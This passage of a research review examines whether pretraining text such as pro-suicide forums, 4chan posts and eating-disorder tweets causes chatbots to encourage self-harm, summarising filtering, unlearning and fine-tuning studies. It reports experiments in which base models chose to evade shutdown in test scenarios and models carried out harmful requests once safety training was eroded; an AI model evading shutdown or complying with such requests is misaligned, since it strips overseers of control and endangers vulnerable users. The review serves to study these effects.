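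Adding up individual effects can also overestimate the combined effect. Suppose thread A explains a piece of forum slang, thread B uses it in an approving reply, and the model learns the habit only if it sees both. Removing either thread lowers the rate of harmful replies by 0.2 points, and removing both also lowers it by 0.2. Adding the individual effects would give 0.4, twice the real figure. A forum with 10,000 pages has about 50 million pairs of pages, and larger groups can interact too, so nobody could check every combination.

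*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed influence scores with the real effects of removing groups of training examples and retraining fairly simple models. The scores correlated well with the real effects but were often far off in size. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) added a term for interactions within the group, which improved the predictions for large groups in linear models. If large language models behave similarly, summed scores might show that one forum matters more than another, but they could not support a claim that a particular forum accounts for a quarter of harmful replies.

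Unlearning avoids this addition, because the model unlearns the whole group at once. It has different problems.

### Why unlearning isn't the same as never having read the text

For the causal test, the researchers took a model that had already learned from the most influential data and trained it further. They deleted nothing from the corpus, although Ai2 describes the test as a way to find out whether the model would get worse if they deleted that data.

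Matlin and colleagues ran the algorithm until the model predicted 200 particular pages about literature as badly as scrambled text. A model that had never seen those pages would still predict them quite well, because it would have learned English and literary conventions from millions of others. The algorithm therefore probably had to damage abilities that the model had learned mostly from other pages, so the loss of accuracy may be much larger than the loss from leaving the 200 pages out of pretraining.

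Unlearning can also remove too little. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a system that records where each piece of training text came from, so users can select exactly the right records to unlearn. In a small test with one model and three authors, the supposedly forgotten content could still be extracted afterwards, because the model's knowledge was not confined to those records. Ai2 reports that in experiments on Olmo-7B, an earlier model, facts that appeared more often in the training data were harder to erase.

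If unlearning one forum doesn't erase a habit, the habit may have many sources. But the algorithm might also have suppressed the forum's text without changing the habit, or failed to change the relevant parameters. Even if the habit does disappear, a model trained from scratch without the forum might still have learned it from other data.

Another option is to design the model so that its sources are easier to separate. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a network with a shared part, which learns from all the data, and a pool of extra neurons, some of which store what is specific to each source. A developer can then remove what is specific to one source without further training, reportedly without reducing the model's general ability. But if several forums expressed the same approving attitude toward self-harm, the model might store it in the shared part, where switching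 off one forum's neurons would not affect it. Developers also can't use this design to investigate models already trained in the ordinary way.

### What a test of one forum would need

Suppose a pro-suicide forum has 10,000 pages in a bin of ten million, or 0.1%. A sample of 10,000 pages from the bin would contain about ten from the forum, and could easily contain only five. It might also contain 200 threads from support forums, because WebOrganizer files mental health under Health whether the replies approve of suicide or urge the writer to wait.

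Let the unit be the standard deviation of page scores in the bin, and suppose that the pages from the pro-suicide forum have an average influence of +2 on harmful replies, the support threads −0.5, and everything else zero. The bin's average is then

(10 × 2 + 200 × (−0.5)) / 10,000 = −0.008

The standard error is 0.01, so this result is indistinguishable from zero. Although the pro-suicide forum's pages have a strong influence, they raise the average by only 0.002, and the support threads lower it by five times as much. A real forum would be even harder to detect, because the classifiers would probably split its threads across several topics and formats.

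The forum therefore needs its own bin, which researchers could build from web addresses. They could also score every page instead of a sample. At the GPU time per document in Matlin and colleagues' study, 10,000 pages would take about 35 GPU-hours. If the errors in the page scores are independent, the standard error of the forum's average would fall from about 0.32 with ten pages to 0.01 with all 10,000. A second bin should contain pages of similar length, date and layout from support forums, so that any difference between the two averages is less likely to reflect subject or style.

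The test questions would have to change as well. Researchers could collect messages from users in distress, pair each with an encouraging and a discouraging reply, and average the difference between the two replies' gradients. In a similar comparison by Matlin and colleagues, the top bin scored 17.6 on SocialIQA questions that the model got right and 4.5 on those it got wrong, which suggests that the bin supported correct answers and not just the general style of the test. The forum would have to score higher for encouraging replies than for discouraging ones.

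For the unlearning test, one copy of the base model would be trained to unlearn the forum, a second to unlearn an equal number of support-forum pages, and a third to unlearn random pages from the same bins. Training should stop when the model predicts the forum's pages about as well as similar pages that were never in its corpus, rather than continue until it predicts them as poorly as scrambled text. All three copies, and a fourth that had unlearned nothing, would then go through the same post-training. Matlin and colleagues measured damage only in the base model, so their results don't show whether an effect remains after post-training.

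The measure would again be the rate of harmful replies. A drop would point to the forum only if it was clearly larger than the drop in the copies that had unlearned support-forum pages or random pages.

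## Removing harmful documents before pretraining

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned from the harmful text. Training a new model without that text measures the effect of removing it more directly. Researchers have published at least three such experiments since 2025, on models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments removed text about hazardous biology, unsafe text in general, and text about AI systems, and their results were quite different.

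Developers filtered toxic language out of pretraining data for years while few researchers studied the consequences. One early study was *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) by Longpre and colleagues. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary, removing toxic text made models worse at classifying text as toxic. Models presumably learn to recognise abuse partly from examples of it, and the same could be true of self-harm. A chatbot has to recognise a veiled suicide plan before it can discourage it, so pages from a pro-suicide forum might contribute both to harmful replies and to the ability to avoid them.

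### Hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) wanted to build open models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, which usually undoes the safeguards added in post-training. The researchers hoped that knowledge the model had never learned would be harder to restore.

Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers and kept the 6,178 that occurred mostly or often in the hazardous papers rather than in general biology. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. A stronger version removed every flagged document,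 which was 8.42% of the web corpus and 9.36% of the later data. A weaker version also removed every flagged document from the web corpus, but passed flagged documents in the later data to a classifier, which removed only 4.96%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The list of terms caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. These documents are much rarer in ordinary web text, so that share must be even lower there, and most of what the filter removed was probably harmless.

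The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Three other models could answer about a third of the questions from the options alone, so the researchers excluded them. On the remaining questions, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder version of the test, the researchers presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

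The experiment had no control model trained without a random 8% of the corpus, but the general tests serve much the same purpose. The unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and the weakly filtered model scored 44.7%. The filtered model did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading, so a loss of general ability can't explain the gap in biology. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions can't explain it either, because extra practice on about 99,000 of them raised both models' biology scores by only about two points.

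O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes a harmful subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Only one kind of attack, which altered the activations directly, was surprisingly effective against filtering, and only on the multiple-choice version of the test.

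This resistance is good evidence that the biology knowledge had come from the removed documents. If filtering had only hidden that knowledge, a little training should have brought it back.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. Likewise, removing a pro-suicide forum from the corpus would not stop a model from using the forum's arguments when a user repeats them.

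### Unsafe text in general

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered for a much broader range of unsafe content. They scored each web page with both a language model and a smaller classifier, from 0 (nothing inappropriate) to 5 (highly unsafe), and kept the higher score. Mild profanity scores 1, a brief mention of self-harm 3, and encouragement of self-harm 4.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus and gave them all the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Every model then refused nearly all of the harmful requests in the tests. Differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries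 out.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone raised the rate by 5.0 points, and the added text then lowered it by 23.8 points. Inserting a warning marker into unsafe training text, and generating replies with a method that avoids the marker, further reduced the rate to 8.4%. The study's overall drop from 38.8% to 8.4% is therefore not evidence that removing harmful pages makes a model safer.

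This result isn't strong evidence that filtering makes a model more dangerous either. At these rates, a five-point difference reaches two standard errors when each model is tested on about 770 independent prompts. But two training runs on identical data might also differ by several points, and Maini and colleagues report only one figure for each version of the corpus.

Their explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the earlier finding about classifying toxic text. The attack success rate after mathematics training depends on how well refusal training lasts, so it is a poor measure of where harmful replies come from. A filtered model might have picked up fewer harmful habits in pretraining and still score worse because its refusals were easier to erode. Comparing base models would separate these two effects, but the published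 comparison covers only the unfiltered model, which carried out 44% of harmful requests, and the model with all the changes, which carried out 11%.

The filter was also too broad to isolate the effect of harmful pages. Keeping only text scored 0 removes a pro-suicide thread, but also a thread in which strangers persuade someone to wait, a news report about a suicide, and anything containing the word "damn". Any change in the rate of harmful replies, including the observed increase, could therefore have come from removing either the promotion of suicide or the discussion of it.

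### How the corpus portrays AI systems

The third experiment comes closer to testing a disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data is full of stories and warnings about AI systems that do. They used the same architecture as O'Brien and colleagues and took that study's unfiltered model as their baseline.

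The researchers' filter removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent machines and creatures, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. For two other models, the researchers kept the original text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of training tokens. One set described AI systems choosing a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, and the other described them considering such an action and deciding against it.

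The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option for an AI assistant, such as accepting or evading a shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks, to check whether any effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

| Model | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
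|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Here filtering did reduce a bad tendency, by 14 points on one question set and 18 on the other. If the article scenarios were independent, 14 points would be more than ten standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each condition had only one run. Adding good examples still reduced the tendency far more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

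All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the bad choice in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with good examples, which also did better than the filtered model. Some effects of pretraining data can therefore survive post-training, at least the fairly simple post-training that Tice and colleagues used. They did not test the reinforcement learning that large developers now rely on.

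Before post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four on the article scenarios, but afterwards it was better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A researcher who measured only base models would have concluded that these documents made the final assistant worse, when in this experiment they apparently made it better. If text from a pro-suicide forum had the same effect, removing it could improve the base model but make the chatbot worse.

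### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with biology seemed to conflict with the results of *Safety Pretraining* and of an experiment with text from the forum 4chan. They proposed that filtering works on knowledge but not on what they call propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A model can't easily work out a precise scientific fact without reading the few documents that contain it, but it can acquire a propensity from many kinds of text because propensities don't depend on precise information.

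They tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' post-trained models, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The researchers attacked both models in several ways and checked their answers to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and much easier to corrupt by filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Filtering had produced much more resistance in their biology experiments, although the models in this test were much smaller.

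The effects of adding text differ too. Adding positive examples greatly improved behaviour in the studies by Maini, Tice and their colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false biology, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents were too incoherent to teach the models false information but familiar enough to help them guess.

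If the distinction between knowledge and tendencies holds, encouragement of self-harm involves both. Specific information about means is knowledge, and removing the few sites that spell it out might make a model less able to supply it. Approval of a user's plan is a tendency, which a model could learn from a pro-suicide forum but also from fiction, song lyrics, or any setting where people support whatever a friend decides. For eating disorders, even the knowledge may be harder to filter out, because planning a severely restricted diet requires only ordinary facts about calories.

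A model can learn to give harmful advice even from training text that seems unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 example dialogues that would give a small model an unwanted behaviour. One of the behaviours they produced was recommending self-harm. Because they used post-training data and looked deliberately for such cases, their result shows that this can happen, but not that such text is a likely source of a chatbot's harmful advice.

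The experiment on AI discussion is the main evidence against the distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Choosing a harmful action is clearly a tendency, and filtering reduced it by a third to nearly a half. The hypothesis could still hold if the base model was using knowledge, predicting what an AI assistant would do from what it had read about AI systems and predicting differently when it had less to read. But a base model's reply to a suicidal message is a prediction too. If the model has learned that such messages receive approval in a certain kind of forum, that is also a fact about the world, and removing the forum from the training data might remove it. The line between knowing how people respond and tending to respond that way is not very clear in a system that learns by predicting text.

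The same experiment suggests that news stories about chatbots that encouraged suicide could also contribute to the behaviour, if models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI systems. A filter aimed at forums would leave these stories in. No one has tested whether they contribute, and they could instead reduce the behaviour, because they almost always condemn what the chatbot did.

The comparison between studies is also weaker than it looks. The biology models had four times as many parameters as the ones in *Safety Pretraining*. The biology study tested what a model knew, while *Safety Pretraining* tested whether a model complied with requests after its safety training had worn down. Both filters removed too much, but they were otherwise very different. The biology study also didn't show that the knowledge is confined to a few documents, since its filter removed about 35 million from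 the web corpus alone. The distinction is a reasonable guess that fits most of the results. A proper test would apply one filter to one corpus and measure both knowledge and compliance in the same models.

### What else the filters remove

The biology filter worked partly because terms such as the names of obscure virus strains rarely appear outside technical discussions. Words about suicide and self-harm appear in pro-suicide forums, support forums, novels and clinical advice, so filtering by a list of words would remove all four kinds of text. In C4, it would discard about seven pages of discussion for every four of promotion, according to the labels in Mendu and colleagues' audit.

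Maini and colleagues' scoring guide gives a brief mention of self-harm the same score as prejudiced remarks about a social group. They also published a list of phrases for estimating how much harmful content a corpus contains. Its suicide and self-harm section includes "suicide hotline", so a page that offers help adds to the count. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models they tried as a scorer, gave a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for suggesting self-harm, apparently because of a joke about the sun. They chose a different model for the final scores.

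Rewriting a page instead of deleting it keeps the information but may remove the good replies to despairing messages that a model could learn from. *Safety Pretraining* rewrites sensitive text as material for children of about 11 to 14, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. A thread in which people who have survived a crisis answer someone who is in one might become a lesson about why suicide is a sensitive subject.

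Filters can also remove text about particular groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each removed, grouped by gender and by whether the person's origins were Western or postcolonial. The five filters that used word lists or classifiers to detect harmful language removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men in nine of ten comparisons, and an equal share in the tenth. For example, the word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actors were the most frequently removed group of Western women, which accounts for some of the gap.

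The five filters differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check, the tool used to clean an older corpus called the Pile, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged as hate speech. Two experiments that both "remove toxic text" may therefore remove mostly different text, which is another reason to compare their results cautiously.

The other two filters selected for quality by comparing pages with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users had recommended. They removed more mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. Using it would therefore raise the concentration of harmful text, much as FineWeb has a larger toxic share than the raw crawl.

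Stranisci and Hardmeier counted well-known people, so their method could not detect the loss of anonymous accounts of recovery. None of the filtering experiments measured that loss either. It may matter out of proportion to the number of pages removed, because the models in the other studies gained so much from examples of good behaviour.

### Removing self-harm pages

No published experiment appears to have removed pro-suicide or pro-eating-disorder pages from a pretraining corpus, trained a new model and measured how often it encouraged self-harm. *Safety Pretraining* comes closest, since its filter removed such pages along with everything else it classified as unsafe. But Maini and colleagues give no separate result for self-harm, and their list of harmful request categories for refusal dialogues, which includes hacking and disinformation, does not mention it.

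Commercial models don't offer a natural experiment. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none has explained exactly what it removed, how, or how well the filtering worked. Some developers probably leave most self-harm text in. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model whose pretraining filters covered sexual and similar content and personal data. Reflection plans to add detection of individual harms, but for now it does its safety work on such subjects mainly in post-training.

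The existing experiments don't show whether removing all the pages that promote self-harm would make a chatbot safer or less safe. It might make a base model less likely to approve of suicide, as removing discussion of AI made base models less likely to choose harmful actions. It might also leave the finished chatbot slightly worse at recognising and resisting a dangerous request. Either way, the studies by Maini and Tice suggest that adding good replies would change a model's behaviour more than removing bad ones.

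An effect from a single forum would be much harder to find. The filters for biology and AI each removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, while a forum that makes up 0.001% of a corpus is more than 8,000 times smaller. Adding documents about badly behaved AI, at a thousand times the forum's share, changed the base model's results by six points on closely related scenarios and had no effect on the others. Influence may not shrink in proportion to size, and a small forum could matter more if it were the only source of some pattern, but these results give no reason to expect a large effect from one forum.

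Pages that promote self-harm are a more practical target as a class, because Mendu and colleagues estimated that they make up between 0.4% and 1.6% of the pages in each web corpus they audited. An experiment with support-forum text as the control and four training runs per condition would need twelve models. O'Brien and colleagues needed 15,632 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, so pretraining twelve models of that size would take about 188,000 GPU-hours. They did their pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract, so an academic group with a large grant could probably afford this experiment, at least with somewhat smaller models.

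## Training on text from harmful communities

Researchers can also add a community's text to the training data and measure what changes. This is easier than removing the text, which requires finding every copy of the community's pages in a web corpus. One study added posts from the forum 4chan to pretraining data, and another fine-tuned models on tweets from eating-disorder communities. Neither tested how a chatbot replies to a user in distress, but both show how readily a model learns to write like a community's members, and the 4chan study also shows how well later training can suppress this.

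### 4chan in the pretraining data

4chan is an anonymous, lightly moderated forum known for abusive posts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4, which they treated as clean text, mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's nominal share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, using different random seeds, and the twelve runs took at most about 2,300 GPU-hours in total.

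They measured toxicity with 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups, and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of unfinished sentences that tend to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100. Toxicity here means abusive language, whereas Mendu and colleagues called a page toxic if it promoted harm, even in polite language.

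The base models became more toxic on ToxiGen with each increase in 4chan's share up to 20%. Li and colleagues give exact scores for untreated base models only at 0% and 10%, and the rest appear only in a bar chart. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy at 31.2% without 4chan and 32.1% at a 10% share for models trained on equal numbers of tokens.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a prompt instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes but not its parameters. They also tried two standard kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference data. In the table, lower values are better throughout, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

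| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
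| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning but large after DPO, which barely improved the clean model. More 4chan data did not always help. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and DPO's benefit shrank again at 20%, where the scores were 29.3 and 16.0.

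Strong steering is less impressive than it looks because it made the model much worse at predicting text. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model gave each correct token, on average, only about 54% of its former probability. It is fairer to compare the two models at similar losses. Medium steering left the 4chan model at 2.85, and strong steering left the clean model at 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues used ToxiGen text to train the probes that located toxicity inside the models, which may be why the 4chan model compared so much better on ToxiGen.

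They also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. If the results are independent, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Why toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues' explanation begins with how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's activations, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept P as its largest overlap with any other concept Q:

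E(P) = max |v(P) · v(Q)|

where v(P) and v(Q) are the two directions, each with length one. Suppose the overlap between toxicity and religion is 0.8. Moving the activations two units away from toxicity then also moves them 1.6 units along the religion direction, which would damage ordinary writing about religion. With an overlap of 0.2, the same move has a side effect of only 0.4.

The researchers first tested the idea in a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards that of the other patterns. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may have no separate direction for abuse.

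In the larger models, a probe (a simple classifier) was trained on each of the 384 attention heads to recognise toxic text from the head's activations. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model, and more heads had especially accurate probes. The number of heads with especially accurate probes matters for steering, which acted on only 30 heads.

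The explanation is plausible, but something other than a clear representation must matter too. Probes worked better on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the clean model, yet the 25% model was harder to steer than the one with 10%. Preference training might also work better on a model that produces both toxic and polite text, because the training can then contrast the two. That would fit the results of Maini, Tice and their colleagues, whose models also sometimes behaved better after post-training if pretraining had included bad examples.

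The experiment did not test the same amount of text from a polite forum, which might have produced some of the same benefit. Adding 4chan gave the models extra text, and that text was conversational, while C4's rules had removed many casually typed lines. The benefit could therefore come from abuse, from informal conversation or from both.

Li and colleagues showed that toxic pretraining data can help later correction in a model with one billion parameters, but not that the effect survives in a chatbot hundreds of times larger with far more post-training. They say that 10% 4chan data suited their small models and that developers should find their own figure by experiment. Even the smallest share of 4chan data they added was also far above what *Beyond the pale* (2026) found in the training data it sampled. It estimates that extremist texts make up about one in 2,000 documents, roughly a hundredth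 of that share.

The larger uncertainty is whether models represent encouragement of self-harm the way they represent abuse. Abusive language is easy to recognise, so a model can plausibly store it as one direction. But a kind reply that approves of a suicide plan has much in common with a kind reply that doesn't. Nobody has tested whether training on more of the approving replies helps a model tell the two apart.

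### Models trained on eating-disorder communities

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, studied communities much more closely related to self-harm. They wanted models to reproduce a community's views, including harmful ones, so that researchers could study its attitudes without questioning vulnerable people.

The researchers searched Twitter for terms about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users posted between October 2022 and March 2023. They grouped users who often retweeted one another and sorted the main groups into six communities. For each community, they fine-tuned a separate Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets, presented as answers to instructions such as "What would you tweet?" They mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the models could still follow other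 instructions.

The fine-tuned models picked up the communities' language. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets. In each pair, one tweet came from a fine-tuned model and the other from a model that had only been shown 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The annotator judged the fine-tuned model's tweet the better match in 248 pairs. A classifier trained to identify which community a tweet came from scored 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's.

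The fine-tuned models then answered each question from a standard screening test for eating disorders 50 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. The first measure is a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight, and the other three are yes-or-no signs of higher risk.

| Community | Tweets | Weight concern | Weight very important | Afraid of gaining weight | Harmful weight control |
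|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 10,000 | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto and diet | 10,000 | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-loss drugs | 10,000 | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 3,300 | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy lifestyle | 10,000 | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 2,900 | 13.3 | No | No | No |

The best evidence comes from comparing the first and last rows. Both models started from Llama 3 and were trained on the same general examples, and both communities discuss eating disorders, but one promotes the disorders and the other attacks people who promote them. If the scores reflect what the models learned, the difference comes more from the communities' attitudes than from their subject.

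The individual answers make that doubtful. The pro-eating-disorder model chose the third option, "c", on four of the five questions behind its weight-concern score. A model that chose "c" every time would score 50 and meet the first two yes-or-no criteria, even if it had learned nothing about eating disorders. On the remaining question, the pro-eating-disorder model answered that it worried about its weight a little less than other people. Chu and colleagues don't report repeating the test with the options in a different order, which would have shown whether the model favoured one letter.

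Some of the yes-or-no results also conflict with the published answers. The keto, body image and healthy lifestyle models gave identical answers about harmful weight control, but only the keto model was scored "yes". The anti-eating-disorder model answered that it was moderately afraid of gaining weight, which should have counted as a "yes" under the study's rule.

The study also lacks the most obvious control, which is an ordinary Llama 3's score on the questionnaire. The prompted model served as a baseline only for the generated tweets. Without that score, we can't tell whether training on pro-eating-disorder tweets raised that model's score to 45 or training on the other communities' tweets lowered the other models' scores. The evidence that the models learned to write like their communities is much better than the evidence that they acquired unhealthy beliefs.

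Later work has mostly moved away from eating disorders. *STEER-BENCH*, by Chen, He and colleagues from the same research group, tests how well models adapt to the norms of 30 contrasting pairs of Reddit communities. *Modeling Community Attitude through Reaction Tone* compares models' simulated reactions to news with those of real communities, and says faithful representation remains "a critical challenge".

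Two other studies have better controls but use milder text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) continued pretraining models on either junk or control posts from Twitter. It reports that the junk caused lasting cognitive decline and that dark personality traits emerged with one type of junk. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) prompted models to reply constructively to 128 toxic messages. The model's replies never crossed the toxicity threshold without fine-tuning, but every version fine-tuned on Reddit data sometimes crossed it. The paper lists exposure to hostile conversation as one of three possible explanations.

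### Sufficient and necessary causes

These experiments show that training on a community's text can be enough to make a model write like that community, at least when training concentrates on that text. To establish that a forum is the reason an ordinary chatbot encourages self-harm, researchers would also need to show that removing the forum's text from the training data reduces that behaviour. Removing it might make no difference, because novels, other forums or post-training might produce the same behaviour anyway.

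The 4chan experiment provides some evidence on both questions, since training its clean models is equivalent to removing 4chan from the mixed corpus. Without 4chan, the base model's toxicity was 41.4 instead of 49.5 on ToxiGen and 31.2 instead of 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. So even when 4chan made up 10% of the data, it accounted for only about a sixth of the first score and a third of the second. The remaining toxicity was present in a model trained only on C4. After DPO, however, the model without 4chan was more toxic than the model with it, by 11 and 17 points respectively.

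Chu and colleagues' experiment contains no such comparison, and its conditions made it much easier for the community's text to influence the model. The pro-eating-disorder tweets made up 16% of the training examples. The researchers trained the model on them three times, at the end of its training, then gave it the questionnaire without any further training to suppress what it had learned. A forum in a web corpus might supply 0.001% of the text, scattered among trillions of other tokens, and all of the post-training comes afterwards.

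The forum could still supply far more text in total. If a tweet has 25 tokens on average, 10,000 tweets contain 250,000 tokens, while 0.001% of a five-trillion-token corpus is 50 million. It is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters more, and Tice and colleagues list this as an open question about their own method. They did find that adding examples of well-behaved AI only towards the end of base training worked about as well as spreading ten times as many throughout, an advantage that forum pages scattered across pretraining don't have.

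The effects of even concentrated training can fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that favoured animal welfare. The model scored 76.8% on a test of compassion towards animals, but only 52.2% after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. By then it was level with a model that had learned from question-and-answer pairs instead. Tice and colleagues found more durable effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this may be because those models learned from the documents before any instruction training.

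A fine-tuned model that sounds like a pro-suicide forum would therefore show what such text can do under favourable conditions. This result would make a removal experiment more worthwhile but could not replace one.

### Asserting a view and describing it

News reports about suicide may affect a model differently from forum posts, because the reports rarely side with people who promote suicide. A 2026 experiment on writing about animal welfare is relevant to this difference. For each of ten features of style, such as certainty or emotional language, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of short passages in which only one passage had the feature. They fine-tuned small models on either the passages with the feature or those without it, then measured how strongly each model preferred a pro-animal answer to an alternative with nearly the same vocabulary.

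In Llama 3.2 1B, text that made the writer's position plain produced a stronger preference. Compared with passages that lacked each feature, certainty raised the preference score by 0.19, moral vocabulary by 0.17 and explicit evaluation by 0.16. Hedged language lowered it by 0.14 and concrete sensory description by 0.06. First-person writing made no detectable difference. In the larger Mistral 7B, hedging and concrete description lowered the score about as much as in Llama, but certainty raised it by only 0.01.

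These figures compare two trained models with each other, and assertive text did not always make a model more favourable to animals than it was before training. Llama's score fell from 0.77 to 0.69 after training on confident passages, and to 0.50 after training on the less confident versions. Moral vocabulary raised it from 0.77 to 0.89.

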